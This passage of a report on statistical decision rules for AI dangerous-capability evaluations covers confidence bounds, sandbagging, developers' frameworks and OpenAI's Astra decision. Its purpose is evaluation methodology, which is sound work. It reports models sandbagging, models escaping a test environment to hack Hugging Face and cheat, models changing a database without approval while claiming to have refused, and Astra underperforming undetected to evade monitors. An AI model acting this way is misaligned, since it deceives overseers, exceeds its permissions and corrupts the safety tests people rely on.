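The alternative is a *hierarchical model*, such as the one in UK AISI's HiBayES software. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation data as levels, in which runs belong to tasks, tasks to subdomains and subdomains to domains. The model gives each group its own success rate but assumes that the rates in a level come from a common distribution. This pulls the estimate for a group with little data towards the average of the others, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. The model produces a Bayesian probability distribution for every rate at once.

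Luettgau and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The ordinary average was close to the reasoning score because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical estimate lay midway between the two domains and had a much wider interval. A developer who relied on the ordinary average could have been overconfident about whether the model had crossed a threshold. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a shorter account, adds that the method can also handle tasks that a model always or never solves.

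*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared a hierarchical model with the cluster bootstrap on an agentic benchmark. As the researchers reduced the amount of data, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times as stable as the bootstrap's.

Stable estimates can still have unreliable bounds. In simulations by Pilditch, 94% intervals from a hierarchical model of pass/fail results contained the true rate only about 80% of the time when tasks differed moderately. Pilditch also warns that the intervals can be too narrow for rates near 0% or 100%, because pooling pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. With only eight tasks, the data provide little information about how much tasks differ, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's prior assumptions. An evaluator who wants to claim that a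 capability is absent should therefore simulate cases where the true rate equals the concern rate and check how often the hierarchical model's upper bound falls below it.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

An estimate, however precise, applies only to the elicitation that the evaluator used. A lower bound on the success rate can still hold when the elicitation is poor. If a model succeeds six times with clumsy prompts, someone with better prompts could expect to do at least as well. An upper bound is less reliable, because after 299 failures with clumsy prompts, the success rate with those prompts is probably below 1%, but the rate with better ones could be anything.

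*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities, but that developers cannot know how far beyond those bounds their safeguards need to reach. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a mathematical model of testing over time, also treats test results as estimates of a lower bound.

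Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* instead defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how badly a deployed model could score on some measure of risk. The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the definitions. To get Redwood's upper bound, the developer must construct a realistic stand-in task, bring out the model's best performance on it and extrapolate to real use. If any of these steps goes wrong, the bound can be too low, and the 95% confidence level doesn't account for that.

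Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the set-up would fail to bring it out in any run. However many runs the model fails, the probability that it has the capability can't drop below about 9%, because every run uses the same set-up.

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, has the same effect. A model that recognises a test and fails on purpose will fail every run regardless of its ability, so 299 failures are no more informative than one. Kaur regards this as a single strategy that determines all the results, which limits how much evaluators can learn, however many tests they run.

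Weak elicitation is probably more common. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimate their models by eliciting too little from them, and publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. Capabilities can also grow after an evaluation as people build better *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. *Safety Cases* (2024) concludes that developers who argue that a model is safe because it lacks a capability need a large margin of safety. If later scaffolding might triple the success rate, ruling out a rate of 1% would require an upper bound of a third of a percent today, which takes about 900 failures in a row instead of 299.

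Evaluators can test their elicitation procedure on a *positive control*, a model they know has the capability. If the procedure doesn't reveal the capability in that model, its failure to find it in another model is only weak evidence that the other model lacks it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure works on them.

One trial of a good procedure can provide as much evidence as thousands of weak tests. Kaur's example is an expert campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure is therefore nine times as probable for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one. An evaluator using a fixed set of prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results for equally strong evidence. The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert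 tries, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. If the procedure succeeds against nearly every model, safe or not, a failure provides almost no evidence.

A positive control makes the procedure look more effective than it is if the reference model performs at full capability while the model under test is sandbagging.

### Successes that mislead

A correctly calculated lower bound can also be wrong about the capability. One cause is leaked answers, since a model may have seen the test questions during training or may find the solutions during the test. CSIS describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, disclosed in July 2026, in which models escaped from their isolated environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their scores would have been a poor guide to how well they could do the set tasks, although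 the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST launched a testing programme the same month, using datasets that developers cannot see, to prevent leaks into training data.

Faulty grading is another cause. If the grader passes a share f of failed attempts, an observed success rate r corresponds to a true rate of (r − f)/(1 − f). With six successes in 40 independent runs, correcting for a grader that passes 5% of failed attempts reduces the lower bound from 6.7% to about 1.8%. If the grader instead misses a fifth of real successes, the upper bound from 299 apparent failures rises from 1% to 1.25%.

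Khurdi found that models from one family changed a database without the required approval while stating that they had refused to make the change. A grader who read only the transcript would have missed the change and recorded a safe refusal. Khurdi detected it by comparing the database before and after each run. Evaluators can use this check whenever a task leaves a physical or digital trace.

Finally, the test task may be easier than carrying out the real threat. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that developers cannot test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but can test whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice quiz on making a pathogen. A high lower bound on the quiz score, even if statistically sound, is therefore only weak evidence that the model could help an amateur build a weapon.

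## What developers' frameworks and official rules require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes how they test new models for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches a worrying level. None of the three frameworks states a rule, with a number of runs and a confidence level, for moving from a screening evaluation to a confirmatory one. The companies instead use phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "strong argument", and decide for themselves how much evidence those phrases require.

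### Google DeepMind's light check and full assessment

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, has the clearest two-stage procedure. The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before first releasing a new frontier model externally, it carries out a full "critical capability assessment", although it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A new model therefore normally gets the full assessment regardless of any preliminary test result.

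When Google DeepMind trains a model further, it screens the new version by comparing it with the last one that had a full assessment, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lightweight versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risks.

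Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one is a good safeguard against gradual growth. If the company compared each version only with the one just before it, ten small improvements could each look immaterial and still add up to a large one. But the framework does not define a material increase or specify a test for telling a real increase from chance. Both conditions have to hold, so a mistake about either can produce a false no-go.

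Google DeepMind says the lightweight tests serve "to confirm a model remains below" the company's capability levels. Taken literally, this means showing that the model has not reached those levels, which would require an upper confidence bound. That requirement is an inference, because the company does not say what result would count as confirmation. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

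Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. The company can base these thresholds on expert opinion as well as test results. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response.

A buffer of this kind can partly substitute for a confidence bound. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a true success rate of 10%, and the alert threshold is an observed success rate of 5%. With 40 runs, two successes trigger an alert, and a model with a true rate of 10% has only an 8% chance of getting fewer. With 10 runs, one success triggers an alert, but the same model has a 35% chance of getting none. The protection therefore depends on the number of runs, which the framework does not specify. The buffer also has to allow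 for growth in capability between assessments, which may leave less of it to cover sampling error.

The company may move an alert threshold after a model crosses it, if the company judges the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This makes sense if closer study shows that the original test was too easy. It also lets a company that wants to release the model relax the threshold.

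In Google DeepMind's framework, the burden of proof varies between risks. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", so an unclear result counts as reaching it. The levels for weapons and cyberattacks apply when a model provides enough help to cause serious harm, and the framework doesn't specify how to treat an unclear result for them.

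### Anthropic's strong argument

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no screening stage. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For example, the argument for known chemical and biological weapons should show that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

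This puts the burden on the developer to prove that the model is safe with its safeguards in place, but not that it lacks the capability. A developer can assume that the capability is present and rely on the safeguards, as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5. Its case then depends more on the strength of the safeguards and less on the confirmatory evaluation. Anthropic presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them if other developers do not. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate.

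Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The nearest thing to a trigger is that it also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic mentions no statistical test, so "significantly" presumably has its everyday meaning.

One threshold does include numbers. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together used to give a ninefold gain in a year, they would now have to give an 81-fold gain. Anthropic would count either an observed or an expected doubling. Automation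 only has to be a plausible cause, which is a low standard of proof, but the policy does not specify what happens if the estimated speed-up is 1.8 and the uncertainty extends well above 2.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had more numerical rules. According to the changelog, one reserved 1% of computing power for elicitation and another required a sixfold buffer below the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with more general requirements. It also dropped prespecified evaluations in favour of "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It carried out comprehensive assessments after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, or after six months of improvements to a trained model. Neither trigger depended on the model's test scores. Under the May 2025 version, a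 model that needed stronger safeguards also got a follow-up assessment to confirm that it did not need even stronger ones.

Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed often. These are good reasons not to fix the tasks years in advance, but they do not apply to the standard of proof. A developer could commit to showing, with 95% confidence, that a capability rate is below a stated concern rate, and choose the tasks later. Without a commitment like this, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has changed what it counts as a strong argument to suit its results.

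### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical level for each. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes cheap "scalable evaluations" and less frequent, more rigorous "deep dives", which resemble screening and confirmatory evaluations respectively.

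OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that experts carry out deep dives to make sure that the automated tests "are measuring the right things". A deep dive on a model with a reassuring automated score can also reveal a false no-go, meaning a dangerous capability that the tests missed. Drug developers seldom discover their false no-gos because they rarely retest a drug they have dropped.

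OpenAI's internal reviewers can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, and its leadership makes the final decision. A reviewer who judges the evidence insufficient can therefore prompt a go, whatever the score. AI Lab Watch also notes that OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound on that capability. On that view, a low score alone is weak grounds for a no-go.

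| Developer | What can lead to a deeper evaluation | Form of the trigger | Treatment of unclear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A material gain since the last full assessment, or an alert | Judgement, using scores and expert opinion | Count as reaching the level for stealth; not stated for weapons or cyberattacks |
| Anthropic | No screening stage, but a much more capable model gets a new risk analysis | Judgement | The developer should make a strong argument for safety |
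| OpenAI | A reviewer's request, as well as periodic deep dives | Judgement, using scores and expert opinion | For Astra in 2026, OpenAI added safeguards and kept testing |

### The European code and reporting standards

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI comes closer to a rule about when a cheap screening test is enough. Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that they will often have to use state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. The code applies this principle to risk management generally. Applied to screening, it would let a developer stop after the cheap test only if that test had shown the danger to be absent. If the result was unclear, the developer would go on to a more advanced evaluation.

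The word "conclusively" makes the principle difficult to apply, because no number of failed runs can rule out every possible capability rate. The principle doesn't specify a concern rate or a confidence level, so an evaluator has to choose both.

The code is more detailed about elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and that match what potential attackers could do. Examples include more computing time per answer, better tools and fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task. These measures make an upper bound more trustworthy, but a developer could follow them and still run too few tests to rule out a dangerous capability.

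The Future of Life Institute, which compared eight developers, also notes that some results use "pass@5", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. Pass@5 is a reasonable measure if an attacker can try repeatedly, but evaluators shouldn't compare it directly with a concern rate for single runs. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent run would score 41% on pass@5.

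Guidance on statistics mostly concerns reporting. NIST's work on statistical models helps evaluators calculate uncertainty and decide which kind of accuracy they are estimating. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state the number of runs and the uncertainty in their results. Readers can use those figures to calculate a bound and compare it with any concern rate. But neither document specifies which bound should lead to a confirmatory evaluation, so a developer could observe six successes in 40 runs, report an upper bound of 27.5%, and still decide on a no-go.

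### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI applied such wording in its August 2026 decision about its Astra model. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many" or how often the model has to succeed. A model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts could still be dangerous, since an attacker can run it a hundred times.

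OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI published no score, confidence interval or significance test with this conclusion. It continued to evaluate the model and planned further tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations, which amounts to a go decision.

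OpenAI added protections before it had the confirmatory results. It tightened access to Astra, paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release.

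These precautions raised computing costs and delayed work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and says that many workloads remained on hold until they met the new requirements. Not all of the delay resulted from an uncertain evaluation result, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra.

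OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" suggests an upper-bound rule, but the company also cited strong performance. A pure upper-bound rule would lead to the same decision for a model that failed all five of its test runs, because the upper bound on its success rate would still be 45%. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have acted the same way after a weak result from a test too small to be informative.

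The confirmatory results appeared on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen relevant material in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control of the software much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

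OpenAI also ran expert-led tests on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold.

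The text of the announcement gives no confidence interval for the capability results, and one would probably not have changed the decision. The perfect ExploitBench score would have had a high lower bound, but that bound would not have accounted for the contamination. The interval for the new test could have been wide. If a model succeeded on 10 of 20 tasks, for example, the one-sided 95% bounds would be 30% and 70%. But the working attacks on the browser and operating system were direct evidence that Astra could do what the threshold describes, at least some of the time. It was still uncertain whether success against these targets showed that the model could break into "many" critical systems, and an interval for the benchmark score could not answer that question.

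A confidence interval would have mattered more if the model had failed. With no successes in 20 tasks, the upper bound would still have been 14%, and OpenAI would have had little basis for ruling out the capability.

### Claims of absence in system cards

System cards often include claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, with safeguards to match, and found that none reached High in AI self-improvement. A developer can treat a model as High as a precaution, without proof that it has reached that level. But a finding that a model is below High is a claim of absence, so readers need to know how large a capability the tests could have missed.

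Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview relied on a point estimate, an average of 4.3 critical errors in the virology protocol trial. An interval would not have changed the decision, because even a rough lower bound was above the threshold of 1.8. If the average had been 2.2, an interval could have included values below the threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 95% confidence intervals for some tests of safeguards, which measure how often the model refuses harmful requests from users who try to get around its training. For requests that combine text and images, OpenAI says that a decline in Astra's handling of hateful material is "not statistically significant". Without an interval, readers can't tell whether the decline could be large.

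A claim that a model never does something can be impossible to check if the sample size is missing. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack surrounding computer systems instead of completing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The text of the September announcement does not give the number of tests. Zero attempts in 60 independent tests would leave an upper bound of 4.9% on the rate of attempts, while zero in 3,000 would lower it to 0.1%. A developer relying on this result to justify a release would need to know roughly how many tests were run.

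Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning to the card's section on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card also reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This adversarial result does not show that Astra hid any ability in its ordinary tests, but it means that an evaluator who wants to base a no-go on Astra's failures cannot rely on those monitors to catch deliberate ones.

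## The decision rules compared by calculation

The three developers' frameworks leave evaluators to write their own decision rule. To choose one, evaluators can assume a true capability rate for a model and calculate how often each rule would send that model to a confirmatory evaluation. The calculations below use the running example of 40 runs and a concern rate of 10%. They assume independent runs and good elicitation, so real screening evaluations will usually perform worse.

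### Four rules on 40 runs

Here the lower-bound rule gives a go only if the 95% lower bound on the success rate exceeds 10%, and the upper-bound rule gives a no-go only if the 95% upper bound is below 10%. The point-estimate rule gives a go if the observed success rate is at least 10%, regardless of uncertainty.

Under the three-zone rule, the evaluator decides "go" after eight or more successes and "no-go" after none. After one to seven successes, the evaluator adds 160 runs and applies the upper-bound rule to all 200, deciding "go" if the total reaches 13 successes. The table gives the chance of a "go" under each rule.

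| Rule | Successes needed for a go | True rate 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 8 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4.2% | 56.3% | 94.5% |
| Point estimate | 4 | 0.8% | 13.8% | 57.7% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Upper bound | 1 | 55.4% | 87.1% | 98.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Three zones | 8, or 13 in total after extra runs | under 0.1% | 19.6% | 95.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

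The first three rows are sums of binomial probabilities. For example, a model with a 5% rate fails all 40 runs with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9%, so the upper-bound rule gives a go the other 87.1% of the time. For the three-zone rule, let X be the number of successes in the first 40 runs and Y the number in the next 160. Then

P(go) = P(X ≥ 8) + Σ P(X = k) P(Y ≥ 13 − k), summing over k from 1 to 7

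The lower-bound rule misses about 44% of models whose true rate is 20%, twice the concern rate of 10%. The upper-bound rule misses about one in 7,500 of them, but it also flags 87% of models whose true rate is 5% and more than half of those whose true rate is 2%.

For a model exactly at the threshold, the point-estimate rule has close to a 50% chance of returning a go, although it looks like a sensible compromise at 20%. The minimum estimate in a dual-criterion drug trial behaves the same way. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) reports the same result for factories that approve manufacturing processes by their estimated reliability. Using a lower confidence bound instead protects a factory against approving a bad process, which is the mistake that matters there. In a screening evaluation, the same bound protects against a false go, which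 is usually the less serious mistake.

With 200 runs from the start, the rules differ much less.

| Rule | Successes needed for a go | True rate 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 28 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4.3% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| Point estimate | 20 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 53.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Upper bound | 13 | under 0.1% | 20.4% | 96.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

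All three rules now give the right decision almost every time for models at 2%, 20% and 30%. They still give different results for models at exactly 10%, and more runs will not change that, because the lower-bound rule is designed to stop nearly all such models and the upper-bound rule is designed to pass nearly all of them.

Forty is also an awkward number of runs for the upper-bound rule. With 29 to 45 runs, a single success leads to a go, so each run beyond 29 only gives a harmless model another chance to produce one. With 46 runs, the rule allows one success. Going from 40 to 46 runs cuts the chance of a false go for a model with a 2% rate from 55% to 23%, and a model at the concern rate still has less than a 5% chance of a no-go.

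### More runs in the middle

The three-zone rule performs almost exactly like the upper-bound rule with 200 runs, but it often needs fewer runs. It takes 129 on average if the true rate is 2%, 179 if it is 5%, 191 if it is 10%, 110 if it is 20% and 49 if it is 30%. The evaluator can save more runs by stopping as soon as the model reaches 13 successes, since the decision is then settled. For a model at the concern rate, that typically happens after about 130 runs.

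Looking at the results twice doesn't raise the risk of a false no-go enough to matter here. A model at the concern rate gets a no-go 4.4% of the time, and a model above that rate gets a no-go less often.

A middle zone works better in AI evaluation than in a clinical pilot study, because evaluators can settle a borderline score with new runs. *AgentAssay*, which has a similar "inconclusive" verdict for tests of AI agents, puts the cost of a complex run of a frontier model at $5 to $15. At that price, the 160 extra runs cost $800 to $2,400.

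A decision rule has to specify what happens to borderline cases. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) proposes a check on whether a language model's stated confidence is informative. One of its measures is the share of its errors that a model stands by. If that share is at least 95%, the model's confidence signal counts as invalid when the lower confidence bound is above 90%, and as indeterminate otherwise. Even a model that stands by every error must make at least 35 errors before its signal can count as invalid. The indeterminate label stops people from reading a small sample as a pass, but in a screening evaluation someone still has to choose between go and no-go. If the label meant a no-go in practice, the three-zone rule would be equivalent to the lower-bound rule.

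According to the UK AISI, its template for arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous works well for models with low capabilities, but confidence in the argument should fall as the results approach the threshold. Neither the lower-bound rule nor the point-estimate rule allows for this, since a model that narrowly misses the cut-off gets the same no-go as one that fails every run.

### How few runs change the decision

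If an evaluator does fewer runs but keeps the 95% confidence level, the lower-bound rule gives no-go more often and the upper-bound rule gives go more often.

| Runs | Lower-bound rule: chance of a go at a true rate of 20% | Upper-bound rule: chance of a go at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 100% |
| 20 | 37% | 100% |
| 40 | 56% | 55% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% |
| 200 | 99% | under 0.1% |

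With ten runs, the lower-bound rule misses 88% of models whose true rate is twice the concern rate. The upper-bound rule can't give a no-go with fewer than 29 runs, however harmless the model.

This matters when a developer chooses the number of runs and wants to avoid the confirmatory evaluation. Suppose that evaluation costs the developer $2 million, including the cost of delay, and each screening run costs $10. Under the lower-bound rule, a developer whose model has a 20% rate would raise the chance of a go from 56% to 99% by increasing the number of runs from 40 to 200. This would add about $850,000 to its expected costs, so it has a strong reason to test as little as possible. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer whose model has a 2% rate would lower the chance of a go from 55% to almost zero by making the same increase. The 160 extra runs would cost $1,600 and save about $1.1 million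 in expected costs.

Toxicologists met the same problem with their long-standing practice of setting safe doses from the highest dose at which an animal study found no statistically significant harm. Small studies miss harm more often, so they tend to give a higher "safe" dose. The Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* warns that this discourages larger, better studies. The newer method estimates the dose that causes a chosen small amount of harm and uses the lower confidence limit on that dose. A small study has a wide interval and so gives a stricter limit, which gives a company that wants a higher limit a reason to run a bigger study. The upper-bound rule likewise rewards a developer for running more tests.

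The upper-bound rule doesn't remove every bad incentive. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model a company that knows how good its product is, pays for each observation and needs a significant result to win approval. A company whose product is worse than the regulator's baseline does best by choosing the smallest sample allowed, because it can win approval only by chance and a small sample makes that more likely. Likewise, a developer that knows its model exceeds the concern rate and wants a no-go would choose the smallest sample, 29 runs. Even then, a model with a 20% rate would pass only about once in 650 screenings.

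Repeated attempts make it more likely that a dangerous model will pass. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that a provider who knows a test's false-positive rate may submit many borderline or bad models if the likely gain covers the cost. With 29 runs, a model at the concern rate has a 4.7% chance of a go, so a provider who submits 15 slightly different versions has a better than even chance of getting at least one go.

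*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) suggests how strict a test must be to make such attempts unprofitable. For drug approval, it recommends a significance level of roughly the trial's cost divided by four times the reward for approval. The expense of drug trials already discourages companies from trying their luck with useless drugs, but screening runs are cheap. In this example, 29 runs cost $290 and a no-go saves $2 million, so the formula gives a level of about 0.004% instead of 5%. An evaluator would probably do better to limit the attempts, for instance by pooling results from all closely related versions of a model.

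An evaluator who prefers the lower-bound rule can weaken its incentive to do fewer runs by setting a minimum number. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that raises a safety concern. If that effect is a capability rate of 20%, the minimum is 135 runs, more than three times the number in the example. They also want evaluators to follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. Adding this test would make the lower-bound rule much more like the upper-bound rule.

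### Setting the confidence level from costs

Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls the usual error rates arbitrary because they are set without regard to the relative seriousness of the two errors or what the sponsor already believes about the drug. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) describes Wonnacott's 1986 proposal to choose the significance threshold that minimises the expected loss from mistakes, such as an inspector rejecting a good device or accepting a faulty one.

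For a screening evaluation, let K be the cost of the confirmatory evaluation and M the loss from a miss (a false no-go). A no-go has an expected loss of M multiplied by the probability that the model is above the concern rate. The evaluator should therefore go ahead when

P(capability rate > 10%, given the data) × M > K

or, put another way, when that probability exceeds K/M. The calculation by Kaur for release decisions has the same form.

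Suppose the confirmatory evaluation costs $2 million and a miss costs $100 million (both figures are invented). The evaluator should then run the confirmatory evaluation if there is more than a 2% chance that the model exceeds the concern rate.

Calculating that chance requires a prior, and this section uses the same sceptical prior as before, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which puts the expected rate at 5%. After x successes in 40 runs, the distribution becomes a beta with parameters 1 + x and 59 − x. With no successes, the chance of exceeding the concern rate is 0.2%, so the expected loss from a no-go is $200,000. One success raises the chance to 1.5% and the expected loss to $1.5 million, which is still less than the confirmatory evaluation would cost. Two successes raise them to 5.7% and $5.7 million, so the evaluator should run the confirmatory evaluation. After six successes,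 the expected loss from a no-go is $62 million, about thirty times the cost of that evaluation.

The cut-off of two successes corresponds to an upper-bound rule at 90% confidence instead of 95%. Repeating the calculation for other cut-offs shows how harmful a miss must be to justify each rule under this prior.

| Go with at least | Equivalent rule | Cost of a miss that justifies it, as a multiple of the confirmatory evaluation's cost |
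|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 95% upper bound | 66 to 500 |
| 2 successes | 90% upper bound | 17 to 66 |
| 3 successes | 75% upper bound | 7 to 17 |
| 4 successes | Point estimate | 3.5 to 7 |
| 8 successes | 95% lower bound | 1.2 to 1.3 |

On these assumptions, the lower-bound rule makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is barely worse than paying for an unnecessary evaluation. After seven successes, the rule still gives a no-go, even though there is a 77% chance that the model exceeds the concern rate.

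The prior affects the answer as much as the costs do. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, gives a 7.4% chance that the model exceeds the concern rate after one success, so one success is enough for a go. But this prior implies a 90% chance, before any testing, that the model is above the concern rate, which few people would believe about most dangerous tasks. A beta prior with parameters 1 and 99 instead puts the expected rate at 1%. After six successes in 40 runs, it gives only a 1.2% chance that the model exceeds the concern rate, so the formula gives a no-go. Six successes would be very unlikely for a model with a rate near 1%, so an evaluator who saw them should doubt the prior before trusting the conclusion.

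In medical statistics, too, the best significance level depends on the effects expected. In *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024), the best one-sided level was 0.23 when the true differences in risk between treatments were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. In a more pessimistic scenario, in which few treatments worked, the best level was close to the usual 0.05, because there were few good treatments to miss. An evaluator who expects almost no models to have a capability can likewise justify a stricter significance level, but needs evidence for that expectation.

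The formula also simplifies the loss. Missing a model that succeeds 30% of the time is probably worse than missing one that succeeds 11% of the time, so a fuller calculation would weight each possible success rate by the harm it could lead to. A go also prevents harm only if the confirmatory evaluation detects the capability and the developer acts on the result. If that happens 80% of the time, a go avoids $80 million of the $100 million loss on average, and the break-even probability rises from 2% to 2.5%, but the cut-off in the example stays at two successes.

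Evaluators may not need a precise figure for the loss from a catastrophe, and few could defend one. Under the sceptical prior, any loss between 17 and 66 times the cost of the confirmatory evaluation gives the same cut-off, and people who disagree about the exact figure may still agree that it falls within this range.

### The case for the lower bound

The best argument for the lower-bound rule is that confirmatory evaluations can be scarce as well as expensive. Suppose evaluators screen 100 models, of which 80 have a capability rate of 5% and 20 have a rate of 20%, and laboratories can run only ten confirmatory evaluations. The upper-bound rule gives about 90 go decisions. If the evaluators picked ten of those models at random, only about two would have the higher rate. The lower-bound rule gives about 11 go decisions, nearly all for models with the higher rate, so hardly any evaluations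 would be wasted on models with the lower rate.

Evaluators could do just as well by ranking the 100 models by score and testing the top ten. But raw scores would be misleading if the models had different numbers of runs. Two successes in five runs is a higher rate than 12 in 40, but its lower bound is only 7.6%, compared with 18.3%. Ranking by the lower bound puts the model with stronger evidence of danger first. It also ranks barely tested models low, so evaluators would need to give those models more runs before accepting their low rank.

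A lower bound also helps plan the confirmatory evaluation, which is how Sun and colleagues use it in the CBQ. They present the method only for drug trials, and no published AI evaluation appears to have used it. As a go/no-go rule, the CBQ would be at least as strict as the lower-bound rule. If the confirmatory evaluation had 200 runs, the CBQ would exceed 10% only with at least nine successes in the 40 screening runs. A model with a 20% success rate would reach nine successes 41% of the time, and would meet the lower-bound rule 56% of the time.

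Finally, some decisions do require a credible claim that a capability is present. A regulator that wants to restrict a model, or an outside evaluator whose finding the developer disputes, needs a result that is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The case against it

A go at the screening stage is a decision to run a larger evaluation to find out whether the capability is present. It does not imply that the capability is present. Demanding 95% confidence before a go means trying to settle the question with the cheap screening evaluation, when the larger one is meant to answer it.

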